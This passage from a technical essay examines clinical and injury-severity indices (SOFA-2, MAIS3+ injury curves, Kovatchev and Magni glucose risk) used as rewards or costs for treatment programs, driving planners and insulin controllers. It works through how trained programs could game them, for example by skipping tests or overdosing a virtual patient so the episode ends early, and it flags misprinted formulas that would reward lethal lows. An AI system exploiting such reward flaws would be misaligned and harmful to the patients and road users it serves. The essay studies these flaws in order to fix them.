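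The opposite error, in which a useful treatment earns no reward, is also possible. In CITRIS-ALI, a trial of vitamin C for sepsis with lung injury, fewer patients died in the treated group, but the change in a modified SOFA score showed no trend in favour of treatment. Lambden and colleagues point out that patients who died dropped out of the score analysis. Any very sick patients whom the vitamin kept alive would have stayed in the analysis, and their high scores would have counted in the treated group's results.

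### What SOFA-2 repairs

SOFA-2, the 2025 update, has new rules for drugs and machines. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* describes a panel of 60 experts and records from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. For circulation, the score now adds the norepinephrine and epinephrine doses together. A total of up to 0.2 scores 2, up to 0.4 scores 3, and anything higher scores 4. Any other vasopressor scores 2 when used alone, at any dose, and adds a point when given with a low or medium dose of norepinephrine or epinephrine. Mechanical support for the heart scores 4.

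| Patient | Original SOFA | Original with converted doses | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure 60, no drug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pressure 75, norepinephrine 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure 75, norepinephrine 0.15 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Pressure 75, norepinephrine 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Pressure 75, norepinephrine 0.05 and vasopressin 0.04 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Pressure 75, vasopressin 0.04 alone | 0 | 3 | 2 |

SOFA-2 counts vasopressin, and a small dose of norepinephrine now scores one point higher than no treatment instead of two. But the incentive around vasopressin has partly reversed. Switching from norepinephrine at 0.15 to the equivalent mixture with vasopressin lowered the original score by a point but raises SOFA-2 by a point. Training on SOFA-2 would therefore discourage a program from using a combination that doctors use routinely. Replacing norepinephrine at 0.3 with vasopressin alone would also lower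 the score by a point, and the program could then double the vasopressin without raising the score.

SOFA-2 still gives one point for untreated low blood pressure, however low it is, unless the patient cannot have drugs such as norepinephrine to raise it. This applies when the hospital has none or doctors have agreed to limit treatment. The score then depends on the pressure itself, and a reading below 40 scores 4. A patient with a pressure of 35 therefore scores 4 in a hospital without norepinephrine and 1 in one that has it but doesn't use it. Similarly, a patient without advanced breathing support can score at most 2 for the lungs unless that support is unavailable or ruled out.

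The kidney rules are better because they give a score of 4 both to patients on dialysis for kidney failure and to those who meet the criteria for dialysis but don't receive it, such as a patient with raised creatinine and a potassium level of 6.0 or more. Neither withholding dialysis from such a patient nor using it to lower their creatinine improves the score. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* also welcomes the fixed score for people on long-term dialysis, whom hospitals used to score in different ways. A designer could apply the same idea to circulation by using the blood pressure bands to score every untreated patient, though nobody has validated that version.

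Other changes in SOFA-2 let treatment affect the score in new ways. A patient who takes medication for delirium now scores at least 1 for the brain, even when fully alert, so a program could keep the score a point lower by leaving mild delirium untreated. For sedated patients, SOFA-2 uses the last coma score from before sedation, so the brain score still stays fixed during sedation. The published scoring table has no rule for platelet transfusions.

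Missing tests also keep the score low. The developers recommend entering 0 for a value missing on the first day and carrying the last value forward after that, because an unordered test suggests that the patient is stable. Their data support this for human doctors, since 19.3% of patients with complete measurements died in intensive care, compared with 9.5% when the analysis included patients with gaps. The inference fails when a program skips tests to keep the score low, as in Riachi and colleagues' hypothetical example.

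### Two versions in use

To see how many scores would change, the developers calculated both versions for 289,000 American patients.

| SOFA-2 compared with the original | Share of patients | Typical difference | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 49% | 0 | 4.7% |
| Higher | 11% | 2 points | 13.5% |
| Lower | 40% | 3 points | 8.6% |

SOFA-2's developers took the higher death rate in the second row as a sign that the new version matches organ failure better. Overall, it predicted death about as well as the old one, with an area under the curve of 0.79 against 0.77. Their main aim was to make the points describe current patients sensibly, rather than to improve prediction, and the share of patients with a circulation score of 2 did rise from 0.9% to 8.9%.

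Studies of sepsis patients have found little difference in prediction between SOFA-2 and the original score. Pei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, rescored 1,089 patients from a Chinese drug trial. The median score fell from 7 to 6, and the areas under the curve for death in intensive care were 0.646 for SOFA-2 and 0.641 for the original. Huang and colleagues studied 11,892 patients who had received drugs to support the circulation in their first day, the group most affected by the new drug rules. The total scores performed about equally well (0.731 for SOFA-2 and 0.732 for the original), and the new circulation score did slightly worse than the old one (0.663 against 0.676).

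Huang and colleagues also found that death rates rose with the peak vasopressor dose, from 11% in the lowest of four dose groups to 47% in the highest. They warn that this does not establish an effect of treatment, since doctors give the largest doses to the patients in the most severe shock. A reward that penalizes vasopressor doses relies on the inference they warn against, that the doses themselves cause harm.

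Rewards written before October 2025 use the original score's rules. Starting norepinephrine at 0.15 for a patient with a pressure of 60 adds three points under the original score and one under SOFA-2, so a program trained on the original receives three times the penalty for the same decision. Switching to SOFA-2 is not automatic, because the official definition of sepsis uses the original score and SOFA-2's developers left open whether the new one should replace it. In Pei and colleagues' trial data, 2.2% of patients reached the two-point threshold for sepsis under the original score but not under SOFA-2.

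### Oxygen readings and race

A score can also mean different things in different groups of patients if one of its measurements is less accurate in some groups. When no arterial blood test is available, SOFA-2 allows a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen through the skin. Moreno and colleagues caution that these readings are more prone to bias than blood tests, and cite an analysis of the discrepancies by race and ethnicity. Oximeters tend to read too high in people with darker skin.

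Suppose a patient breathing 30% oxygen has a true saturation that falls from 94% to 88%. SOFA-2 divides the saturation by the oxygen fraction and gives a point at 300 or below, so with an accurate device the ratio falls from 313 to 293 and the lung score rises to 1. With a device that reads three percentage points too high, the ratio falls from 323 to 303 and the score stays at 0. If that error were common in one racial group, patients in that group would be sicker than others with the same total score, and the score would underestimate their risk of death. A program rewarded on those readings would also receive no penalty when these patients' oxygen fell, so the reward would do less to encourage treating them.

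## Simulated driving with serious-injury probability as the cost

A self-driving car has to estimate the harm from a crash that hasn't happened, whereas SOFA scores a patient who can be examined. The car also has to redo the estimate several times a second. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses an injury risk function for this. Its cost is based on the probability of MAIS3+, meaning a worst injury of AIS grade 3 or higher. The planner does not learn, so any fault in the cost directly affects the steering.

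### From a predicted path to a cost

Ten times a second, the planner generates candidate paths covering the next two seconds. A neural network forecasts where every other road user will be, giving a best guess and a spread of likely positions around it. For each road user, the planner calculates the probability p of a collision at each moment from the overlap between that spread and the car's path. It multiplies p by the estimated harm H, and the highest value along the path becomes the risk R for that road user.

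The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B,

Δv(A) = m(B) / [m(A) + m(B)] × √[v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α],

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two come together. The fraction in front gives most of the change to the lighter party. A logistic curve then converts Δv into a probability of MAIS3+:

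H = 1 / (1 + eˣ), where x = c₀ − c₁Δv − c(area).

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash reports, with one curve for people inside vehicles and a higher one for pedestrians and cyclists. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reuse the formula and list c₀ as 4.457, c₁ as 0.177 per metre per second, and c(area) as 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for an impact from behind.

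The planner combines the risks to everyone in the scene into three terms. The first is the average risk. The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which penalises inequality. The third is the largest harm any road user could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ that shrinks it to about the size of the other two. The cost function also includes terms for comfort and travel time.

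Suppose a 1,500 kg car is closing in on a cyclist riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the collision probability is 2%, and γ is 4. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, from the US insurers' research institute IIHS, gives pedestrian risks of 10% at about 15 mph, 32% at 25 mph and 50% at 30 mph. For the cyclist's curve, c₀ = 4.42 and c₁ = 0.33 fit these risks.

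| | Car at 15 m/s | Car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's change of speed | 9.4 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| Harm to cyclist | 0.213 | 0.054 |
| Harm to car occupant | 0.0127 | 0.0121 |
| Average risk | 0.0023 | 0.0007 |
| Inequality | 0.0040 | 0.0008 |
| Worst case | 0.0021 | under 0.0001 |

With equal weights, slowing down cuts the risk cost by more than four fifths, and the planner sets this against the lost time.

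About nine tenths of the occupant's harm in this example is an artefact of the curve, which gives a harm of 0.0115 even when Δv is zero. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, acknowledges the error but considers it unimportant, because two objects at a standstill don't collide. But a car's Δv is also close to zero when it hits a cyclist, however fast it was going. The error is small compared with the cyclist's harm, though it always favours the people in the car.

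The planner needs several terms because using any one alone can lead to absurd choices. In Geisslinger's example, a planner using only the equality term would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them. With only the worst-case term, it would accept certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to avoid a 50% chance of a harm of 1 to each person.

### What happened in 2,000 scenarios

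Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" version that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard version that ignored risk. Nearly all the risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

The ethical and selfish versions, which both considered risk, lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical version slightly raised the car's own risk and substantially lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, however, total harm to other road users was similar under the two versions. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model.

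These results are good evidence that the planner can redistribute H as its designers intended, but not that H tracks injury, because the same model of harm scored the outcomes. The same caution applies to *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), which reports that a modified planner cut total calculated harm from 11.50 to 9.86 for its own car and from 10.84 to 8.30 for third parties.

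The 2022 test weighted the three terms equally. Geisslinger later asked 247 volunteers to choose between distributions of risk and derived weights from their answers. The volunteers favoured low total risk and gave little weight to equality, but in the simulations the equality term seemed to do the most to protect pedestrians and cyclists. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and Geisslinger presents the survey mainly as a method for setting the weights.

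### What the yardstick ignores

Suppose a planner must choose between a certain crash with a Δv of 5 metres per second and a 10% chance of a crash with a Δv of 20. The occupants' curve gives harms of 0.027 and 0.286. Multiplying these by the crash probabilities gives risks of 0.027 and 0.029, so the planner scores the two options almost equally. The probabilities of MAIS3+ would not change if the slower crash were certain to break someone's wrist, a grade 2 injury, or if half the serious injuries in the faster crash were fatal.

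Leaving out deaths matters most at high speed, where the curve flattens. On the pedestrian curve from the worked example, braking from 15 to 10 metres per second before hitting someone lowers the probability of serious injury by 38 percentage points, while braking from 25 to 20 lowers it by only 8. At those higher speeds a serious injury is nearly certain either way, but braking can still affect whether the person survives.

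Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left death out because they did not want to decide in general whether death or a lifelong disabling injury is worse. They looked for relationships that hold whatever one's ethics, such as higher speed causing more harm. That works when the planner compares two crash speeds for one person, since any measure that rises with speed ranks them the same way. But the approach fails when the planner has to weigh a likely minor crash against an unlikely severe one, or one person's injury against another's, because the size of H then matters as well as its order.

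Choosing MAIS3+ to avoid ranking injuries still imposes a ranking. It gives death and a grade 3 fracture the same weight, and it gives no weight to the less severe injuries that caused most of the lasting impairments in the Swedish records. A designer who is unsure whether disability is worse than death has little reason to give most disability zero weight.

The planner also leaves out age and sex. Geisslinger and colleagues justify this by citing the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries. Geisslinger adds an EU rule from 2022 that forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. But the *Equitable Occupant Protection Report*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, notes earlier findings that age, sex, height, weight and body shape all influence the risk of serious or fatal injury. If a frail cyclist is twice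 as likely as an average cyclist to be seriously hurt at a given speed, the planner will pass that cyclist with twice the risk it calculates.

Predicting that an 80-year-old's bones break more easily is different from valuing an 80-year-old's life less. The prediction alone would make the car more careful around older people. The EU's expert group has asked designers to redress inequalities in vulnerability. The planner does this for cyclists as a class but makes no further adjustment for frail ones. There is still a practical case for the rule against using personal characteristics, since the car would have to guess ages from camera images. Better predictions would also mean that hitting a robust young adult had the lowest predicted harm.

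### Crashes that no human driver has had

The harm curve is based on reported crashes. In the US reports, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than the same impacts on the passenger side because there is always a driver and often no passenger. Geisslinger and colleagues corrected for this by making the curve symmetrical. Otherwise, a planner could have lowered its cost by turning the passenger side towards an oncoming car, even with a passenger sitting there.

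Other gaps are harder to see in advance. Minor crashes often go unreported, which makes low-speed crashes look more dangerous than they are. NHTSA warns that similar curves, fitted to a different US crash database, might not hold for a very different sample of crashes. A planner that chooses the angle and point of impact produces such a sample. The formula would assign a 3% chance of serious injury to a sideswipe that changes a cyclist's speed by 3 metres per second, even if the cyclist then falls under a lorry in the next lane. It also has no term for vehicle height, though IIHS found that taller vehicles make higher speeds even more dangerous for pedestrians.

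These are consequences of the formula, but Geisslinger and colleagues do not report the planner exploiting them. In ordinary driving, where the planner mostly chooses between keeping back and passing a little wider, the curve probably gives the safer option a lower injury probability. Its predictions are weakest for deliberate choices between crashes, which are also the cases that ethical debate about self-driving cars has focused on.

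### The helmet argument

The engineer Noah Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin both used an example to argue against minimising expected injury. A self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so under this rule the car steers towards that rider. The rule penalises people for protecting themselves, and if it became widely known, some riders might decide they were safer without a helmet.

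If a rider's chance of serious injury in a collision is 25% with a helmet and 40% without, a planner that minimises average risk hits the helmeted rider unless that collision is at least 1.6 times as likely as one with the unhelmeted rider. Fitted models can contain much larger effects. In a US side-crash model reported by the National Academies, wearing a seat belt lowers an occupant's predicted injury risk as much as reducing the lateral change of speed by 7 metres per second. A planner using that model would strongly favour hitting the car whose occupants were wearing seat belts.

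Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would not make this choice, because its harm formula includes neither helmets nor belts. Leaving the information out is the simplest reply, but it has the same drawback as leaving out age. The logic of the helmet case still applies in another form, because the planner would hit a car rather than a cyclist when the other risks are equal. Few people would object to that. They seem to object less to steering towards the better protected than to doing so when the protection was a responsible choice.

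Their responsibility term addresses this more directly. If a road user helped create the danger, the term reduces the risk counted for them by a fraction r, always below 1. If the law requires helmets and the planner counts riding without one as a violation, the unhelmeted rider's 40% risk becomes 40% × (1 − r). The car then spares the helmeted rider once r exceeds 0.375. But this means weighting the unhelmeted rider's safety at less than 63% of the other's, a heavy penalty for a traffic offence, and Geisslinger concedes that people could see the term as punishment. The car also can't distinguish a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road from one who is fleeing an attacker.

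Another problem with the published formula is that it divides the sum of risks by the number of road users, n, but subtracts the responsibility discounts without dividing them. The net weight on a person's risk in those two terms is therefore 1/n − r. With four road users and an r of 0.5, the weight is −0.25, so these terms reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say the algorithm should never seek to do this, so the missing division is probably a slip in the printed formula. Their simulations would not have revealed it, because the other road users followed fixed paths and the responsibility term was switched off.

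Another reply is that a good planner should rarely face such a choice. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only when every available path does. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car has to stay behind. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* derives such a limit by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. In Geisslinger's simulations, the limit reduced risk but hardly changed how it was distributed. The limit makes the helmet case rarer but doesn't resolve it, because when every path exceeds the limit, the planner goes back to minimising the risk cost.

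Other writers start from what the car owes each person. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) base their approach on the moral claims road users have on the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that the car must consider the risk from each road user's own perspective. On either view, a designer could hold that a helmet does not weaken its wearer's claim to safety, but someone would still have to decide how strong each claim is.

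### Other ways to put severity into the cost

Some designers set the severity values by hand. Wang and Gerdts (2024), in *Path Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Collision Severity*, gave pedestrians a value of 40, buses 30, cars 20 and buildings 10. In one simulation, the car had two pedestrians on one side and four on the other. When they assumed that one of the two was a child and raised the child's value to 200, the car passed on the side away from the child. Their cost function squares these values, so a fivefold increase gave the child 25 times the weight of an adult. They say an expert commission should set the real numbers. The squaring is a reason to show the commission the whole formula as well as the table of values.

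*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) considers a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. It predicts the danger to the occupants from how far the front of the car would crumple, and the danger to the pedestrians from the impact speed. The car steers towards whichever option has the lower cost. Comparing the two requires converting crumple distance into the same units as pedestrian injuries, and that conversion determines whether the occupants or the pedestrians are hurt.

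*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that runs several complete driving programs in parallel, checks each one's planned path against what all of them perceive, and switches between them when a path becomes too risky. It bases collision severity on injury curves that run from 0 at very low impact speeds to 1 at high speeds. It then adds 1 to the severity of every collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, so that even the slowest of these has a severity above 0.

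This is a sensible repair for a scale that ignores minor injuries, since even a gentle bump now carries a substantial penalty. But it also compresses the scale so that the worst collision counts only twice as much as the mildest. A harmless touch that is certain to happen is therefore penalized as much as a 50% chance of the deadliest crash. A smaller constant would preserve more of the difference. The compression matters less in the Safety Shell than it would in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, because the Safety Shell's main task is to detect an unacceptable risk early enough to switch to a safer path.

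Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses injury models to evaluate driving. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians* describes injury-risk curves fitted to German crash investigations from 1999 to 2021, with separate versions for passenger vehicles and for heavy trucks and buses. Each version covers four severity thresholds, from AIS2+ to AIS5+. An evaluator can therefore see whether a software change prevents moderate injuries while adding critical ones, which a single MAIS3+ figure would not show. The evaluator can keep the four numbers separate, but a planner would have to combine them.

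The car does not choose its manoeuvres by their score on the injury model, so its crashes are less likely to be ones whose injury risk the model underestimates. That protection would weaken if engineers repeatedly chose software versions by the same score. German crash data may also fit American streets poorly because the vehicles there are different.

### Planners that learn

Li and Okhrin used reinforcement learning to train a driving program on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes, with the harm formula and cost terms from Geisslinger and colleagues. Training rewarded the program for speed, progress and arrival, and aimed to keep its accumulated risk cost below a limit. They tested it on 75 new scenes.

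| Training, with the strictest limit where one applied | Average risk to own car | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Limit on risk to own car only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit on risk to everyone | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The program trained to consider the risk to everyone was also the safest for its own occupants. Li and Okhrin suggest that considerate driving avoids conflicts that endanger both sides. In one scene, this program stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road, while the program trained without a risk cost tried to squeeze past. The way they included risk in training also mattered. When Li and Okhrin subtracted the cost for everyone from the reward instead of limiting it, the risk to others was 0.158, hardly better than the 0.164 for the corresponding selfish version.

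Li and Okhrin list only one set of speed coefficients, which match the curve for people inside vehicles. For a pedestrian hit by a car at 25 mph, that curve gives about a 7% chance of serious injury, compared with IIHS's 32%. A program trained this way would underestimate a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at that speed by a factor of four or more. Its risk score would not reveal the error because, as in the 2022 study, the score comes from the formula used in training. A separate collision penalty, set at 15 for pedestrians and cyclists and 10 for vehicles, partly compensates.

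In *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios*, Wei and Wang (2024) trained a network to forecast how all the vehicles in a scene would move, and used the harm formula to penalize risky forecasts. A forecast should put accuracy before safety, but the penalty works against this because the network can reduce it by predicting that other drivers will keep out of the way, whether or not they will. There is no sign of this problem in the reported accuracy, which beat rival methods by at least 26.5% in accident scenes.

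*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) provides the clearest observation of a trained driver ignoring what its reward omits. It tested three learning methods under a deliberately defective reward, in which hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist brought no penalty and did not end the episode. One program, whose reward favoured smooth driving, kept going and responded little to vehicles or people. Another took part of its reward from a model that compared camera images with a verbal description of a car accident. It had about 608 collisions with pedestrians and two-wheelers during training, the most of the three, because the description did not cover such collisions. The method that *DriveVLM-RL* proposes, which used a broader visual judgement of danger, protected pedestrians and riders best. None of these rewards used an injury scale.

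## Simulated diabetes care with a glucose risk index as the reward

Diabetes researchers have used a published harm index as the reward for training insulin-dosing programs in simulation, where dosing errors cannot hurt anyone. People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can cause coma or death within hours. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that chooses the dose, typically every five minutes.

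### Two risk curves

The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Dangerous lows occupy a narrow band, roughly 20 to 70, and dangerous highs a wide one, from 180 to about 600, so an ordinary average of a patient's readings mostly reflects the highs. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues corrected for this in 1997 with a formula for summarising patients' records. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, gives it as

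f(g) = 1.509 × [(ln g)¹·⁰⁸⁴ − 5.381], risk = 10 × f(g)²,

where g is glucose in mg/dL. The risk is zero near 112 mg/dL and reaches 100 at both 20 and 600. Averaging the risk of the low readings gives the Low Blood Glucose Index, and the high readings give a matching High Blood Glucose Index. The low index predicted about 40% of later episodes of severe low glucose, compared with 18% for an earlier model.

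Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, kept the form but changed the constants to suit the scoring of simulated insulin controllers. They required a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and equal risks at 50 and 400. Solving those conditions gives

risk = 10 × {3.5506 × [(ln g)⁰·⁸³⁵³ − 3.7932]}²,

which is zero near 139 mg/dL.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
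|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 84 |
| 50 | 23 | 56 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25 |
| 85 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 139 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 280 | 29 | 25 |
| 400 | 57 | 56 |

Both curves are steeper on the low side. Patek, Breton and colleagues explain that a reading 40 mg/dL below 110 carries a significant risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), while a reading 40 mg/dL above it causes no major concern. *A closed-loop artificial pancreas based on risk management* (2011) adds that a pump that delivers only insulin cannot undo a dose.

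The Magni curve goes much further than the Kovatchev curve in this direction. It gives a patient held all day at 200 mg/dL, which is outside the target range, about half the risk of one held at 85, which is inside it. The Kovatchev curve ranks them the other way round. When risk is summed over time, one hour at 40 mg/dL adds as much risk under the Magni curve as a whole day at 180. A program that minimises the sum will always treat the two as equally bad, which a doctor reviewing a logbook never has to do.

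### Training on the Magni risk

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used the negative of the Magni risk as the reward. It trained a separate program for each of 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) in an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Every five minutes, the program received the past four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses and chose the next dose. It received no information about meals, so it had to infer them from rising glucose.

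The comparison was a standard feedback controller, which sets the dose from how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. Fox and colleagues tuned this controller to minimise the same risk. They also tested versions of both in which the patient announced each meal and received a calculated dose for it. They tested each program on 3,000 simulated days per patient, in runs of ten days.

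| Controller | Median risk | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time above 180 | Runs with a catastrophic low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.9 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| Trained | 6.5 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| Standard, meals announced | 8.3 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| Trained, meals announced | 4.2 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

With announced meals, training halved the risk but raised time in range by only 0.6 percentage points. The program nearly eliminated lows but allowed more highs, as the shape of the curve suggests it would. This is arguably the right tradeoff, because a pump can kill by overdosing. Fox and colleagues had also tried rewarding time in range and closeness to a target glucose, but chose the Magni risk because it led to fewer lows.

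The reward also doesn't penalize insulin use, so a program could use more than it needs to as long as glucose stays near the target. Fox and colleagues note this limitation and suggest adding a term for resource use.

### Why ending the episode can pay

A reward equal to minus the risk is never positive, so an early death can produce a higher return than survival, as it can with a penalty equal to the current SOFA score. If the simulation stops when glucose reaches an extreme, a program can therefore increase its return by reaching that extreme quickly.

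Suppose a program holds a virtual patient at a risk of 8 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is

−8 / (1 − 0.99) = −800.

Now suppose another program overdoses the patient, and glucose falls through the stopping limit after an hour. If the risk averages 60 over those 12 steps, the return is

−60 × (1 − 0.99¹²) / (1 − 0.99) = −682.

The second return is higher, so the reward favours the overdose. The incentive is strongest early in training, when control is poor. A program that averages a risk of 20 has an expected return of −2,000 if it keeps the patient alive.

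Fox and colleagues saw this problem and added a penalty of 100,000 for letting glucose fall below 10 mg/dL or rise above 1,000 mg/dL. This penalty is large enough to remove the incentive. Between those limits, the Magni risk is highest at 10 mg/dL, where it is about 400. A patient who stayed there forever would produce a return of about −40,000, which is still better than −100,000.

On six of the virtual patients, the penalty cut the share of runs with a catastrophic low (glucose under 5 mg/dL) from 4.2% to 0.2%. This does not prove that the programs trained without the penalty had learned to end episodes as an exploit. A program that had fully learned the exploit would fail in nearly every run, and unstable training can also cause occasional overdoses. However, Fox and colleagues normally discarded any version of a program that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in a validation run, which would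 have removed the most blatant cases before the final test.

When Fox and colleagues adapted an already trained program to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward. The reward at each step is then positive as long as glucose stays between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, so keeping the patient alive increases the total reward. Outside that range, rewards are negative and the incentive to end the simulation early returns, but this matters less for a program that already keeps patients well inside the range.

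Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all episodes have the same length. But if the program's actions affect when an episode ends, the constant rewards keeping the patient alive. A clinical index has no natural reason to include such a constant, because its users never had to consider that a patient's death could improve the average.

### Copying the formula

The position of one bracket in the Magni formula decides whether the safest glucose level is healthy or lethal. The equation printed by Fox and colleagues is

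risk = 10 × [3.35506 × (ln g)⁰·⁸³⁵³ − 3.7932]².

The first constant now multiplies only the logarithm term, when it should multiply the whole difference. This moves the point of zero risk from 139 mg/dL to 3.2 mg/dL, far below a survivable level. The risk at 139 mg/dL rises from zero to about 800, and any fall in glucose toward 3.2 mg/dL improves the reward.

The results show that the bracket error is only typographical. Under the printed equation, median risks between 4 and 9 would require glucose below 5 mg/dL, which Fox and colleagues define as a catastrophic failure, but their virtual patients spent more than 70% of the time in the target range. Fox and colleagues also state that the risk is 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, which is true only with the bracket in its original place.

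The constant 3.35506 looks like a separate typo for 3.5506, with an extra digit. With the correct bracket, it gives a risk of 22.3 instead of 25 at 70 and 280 mg/dL. It reduces every risk by 11% but doesn't change the zero point or the ranking of glucose levels, so it would matter only slightly, by changing the balance between the risk and a fixed penalty.

Using the wrong unit causes a much larger error. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2025) describes a program trained on US health survey data to recommend diet, exercise and other habits. The paper places the bracket correctly and repeats the constant 3.35506, but gives glucose in mmol/L instead of mg/dL. One mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so the formula as written gives zero risk at 139 mmol/L, or about 2,500 mg/dL. A healthy fasting level of 5.5 mmol/L would have a risk of 561, more than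 double the 252 for a badly diabetic level of 15 mmol/L.

If the software calculated the risk this way, it rewarded lifestyles that raise glucose. Tang also lists the survey's glucose variables in mmol/L, so this may be more than a misprint, although a conversion step in the code would make it harmless. The reported training curves don't settle the question, because they show the reward levelling off, which can happen even if the reward favours the wrong lifestyles.

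*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues, 2020) contains a similar slip in the Kovatchev formula. It prints the multiplier outside the square, as 15.09 × [(ln g)¹·⁰⁸⁴ − 5.381]², where the correct multiplier is 10 × 1.509², or 22.8. The error shrinks every risk by a third, but the risk is still zero at 112 mg/dL, and a planner that minimises the total risk makes the same choices.

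Even an exact copy of the risk index's constants needs a citation to the right paper. In a second simulated trial, reported in *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*, Magni, Raimondo and colleagues set the three constants to 24.7159, 0.3043 and 1.6156, which makes the risk zero at 126 mg/dL.

| Version | Zero risk as printed | Consequence if used as printed |
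|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev formula, as in Sarkar | 112 mg/dL | Intended behaviour |
| Magni formula, 2007 conditions | 139 mg/dL | Intended behaviour |
| Magni formula, second set of constants | 126 mg/dL | Slightly lower target |
| Fox and colleagues | 3.2 mg/dL | Rewards lethal lows |
| Same bracket error with 3.5506 | 3.0 mg/dL | Rewards lethal lows |
| Tang | About 2,500 mg/dL | Rewards high glucose |
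| Yamagata and colleagues | 112 mg/dL | Same ranking, smaller numbers |

Designers who write their own reward can make the same kind of mistake. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the risk index with a reward of 1 for any reading between 100 and 140 mg/dL and less on either side. As printed, the formula gives 60 mg/dL a reward of about −79 and the more dangerous reading of 45 mg/dL a reward of 0. Dividing two of the coefficients by 100 makes the pieces of the formula join smoothly at 54 and 300 mg/dL, so this too is almost certainly a misprint. The corrected formula still gives 350 mg/dL a reward of 0.5 and 65 mg/dL only 0.36, a ranking that probably needs an explicit justification.

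These errors are easy to catch before training by calculating the reward at 40, 110 and 300 mg/dL and checking that it is highest at 110. A clinician who misread the formula while reviewing a chart would notice the mistake when a healthy patient had a risk of 800, but a learning program would not check whether the number was plausible and would optimise it anyway.

### Which reward matches good control?

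In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) compared several candidate rewards on records from real users of a commercial artificial pancreas. They added up each reward for each patient and day, then checked how closely the totals followed standard clinical measures. The Magni risk and a triangular reward had the weakest correlations with time in range and with time below 70 mg/dL.

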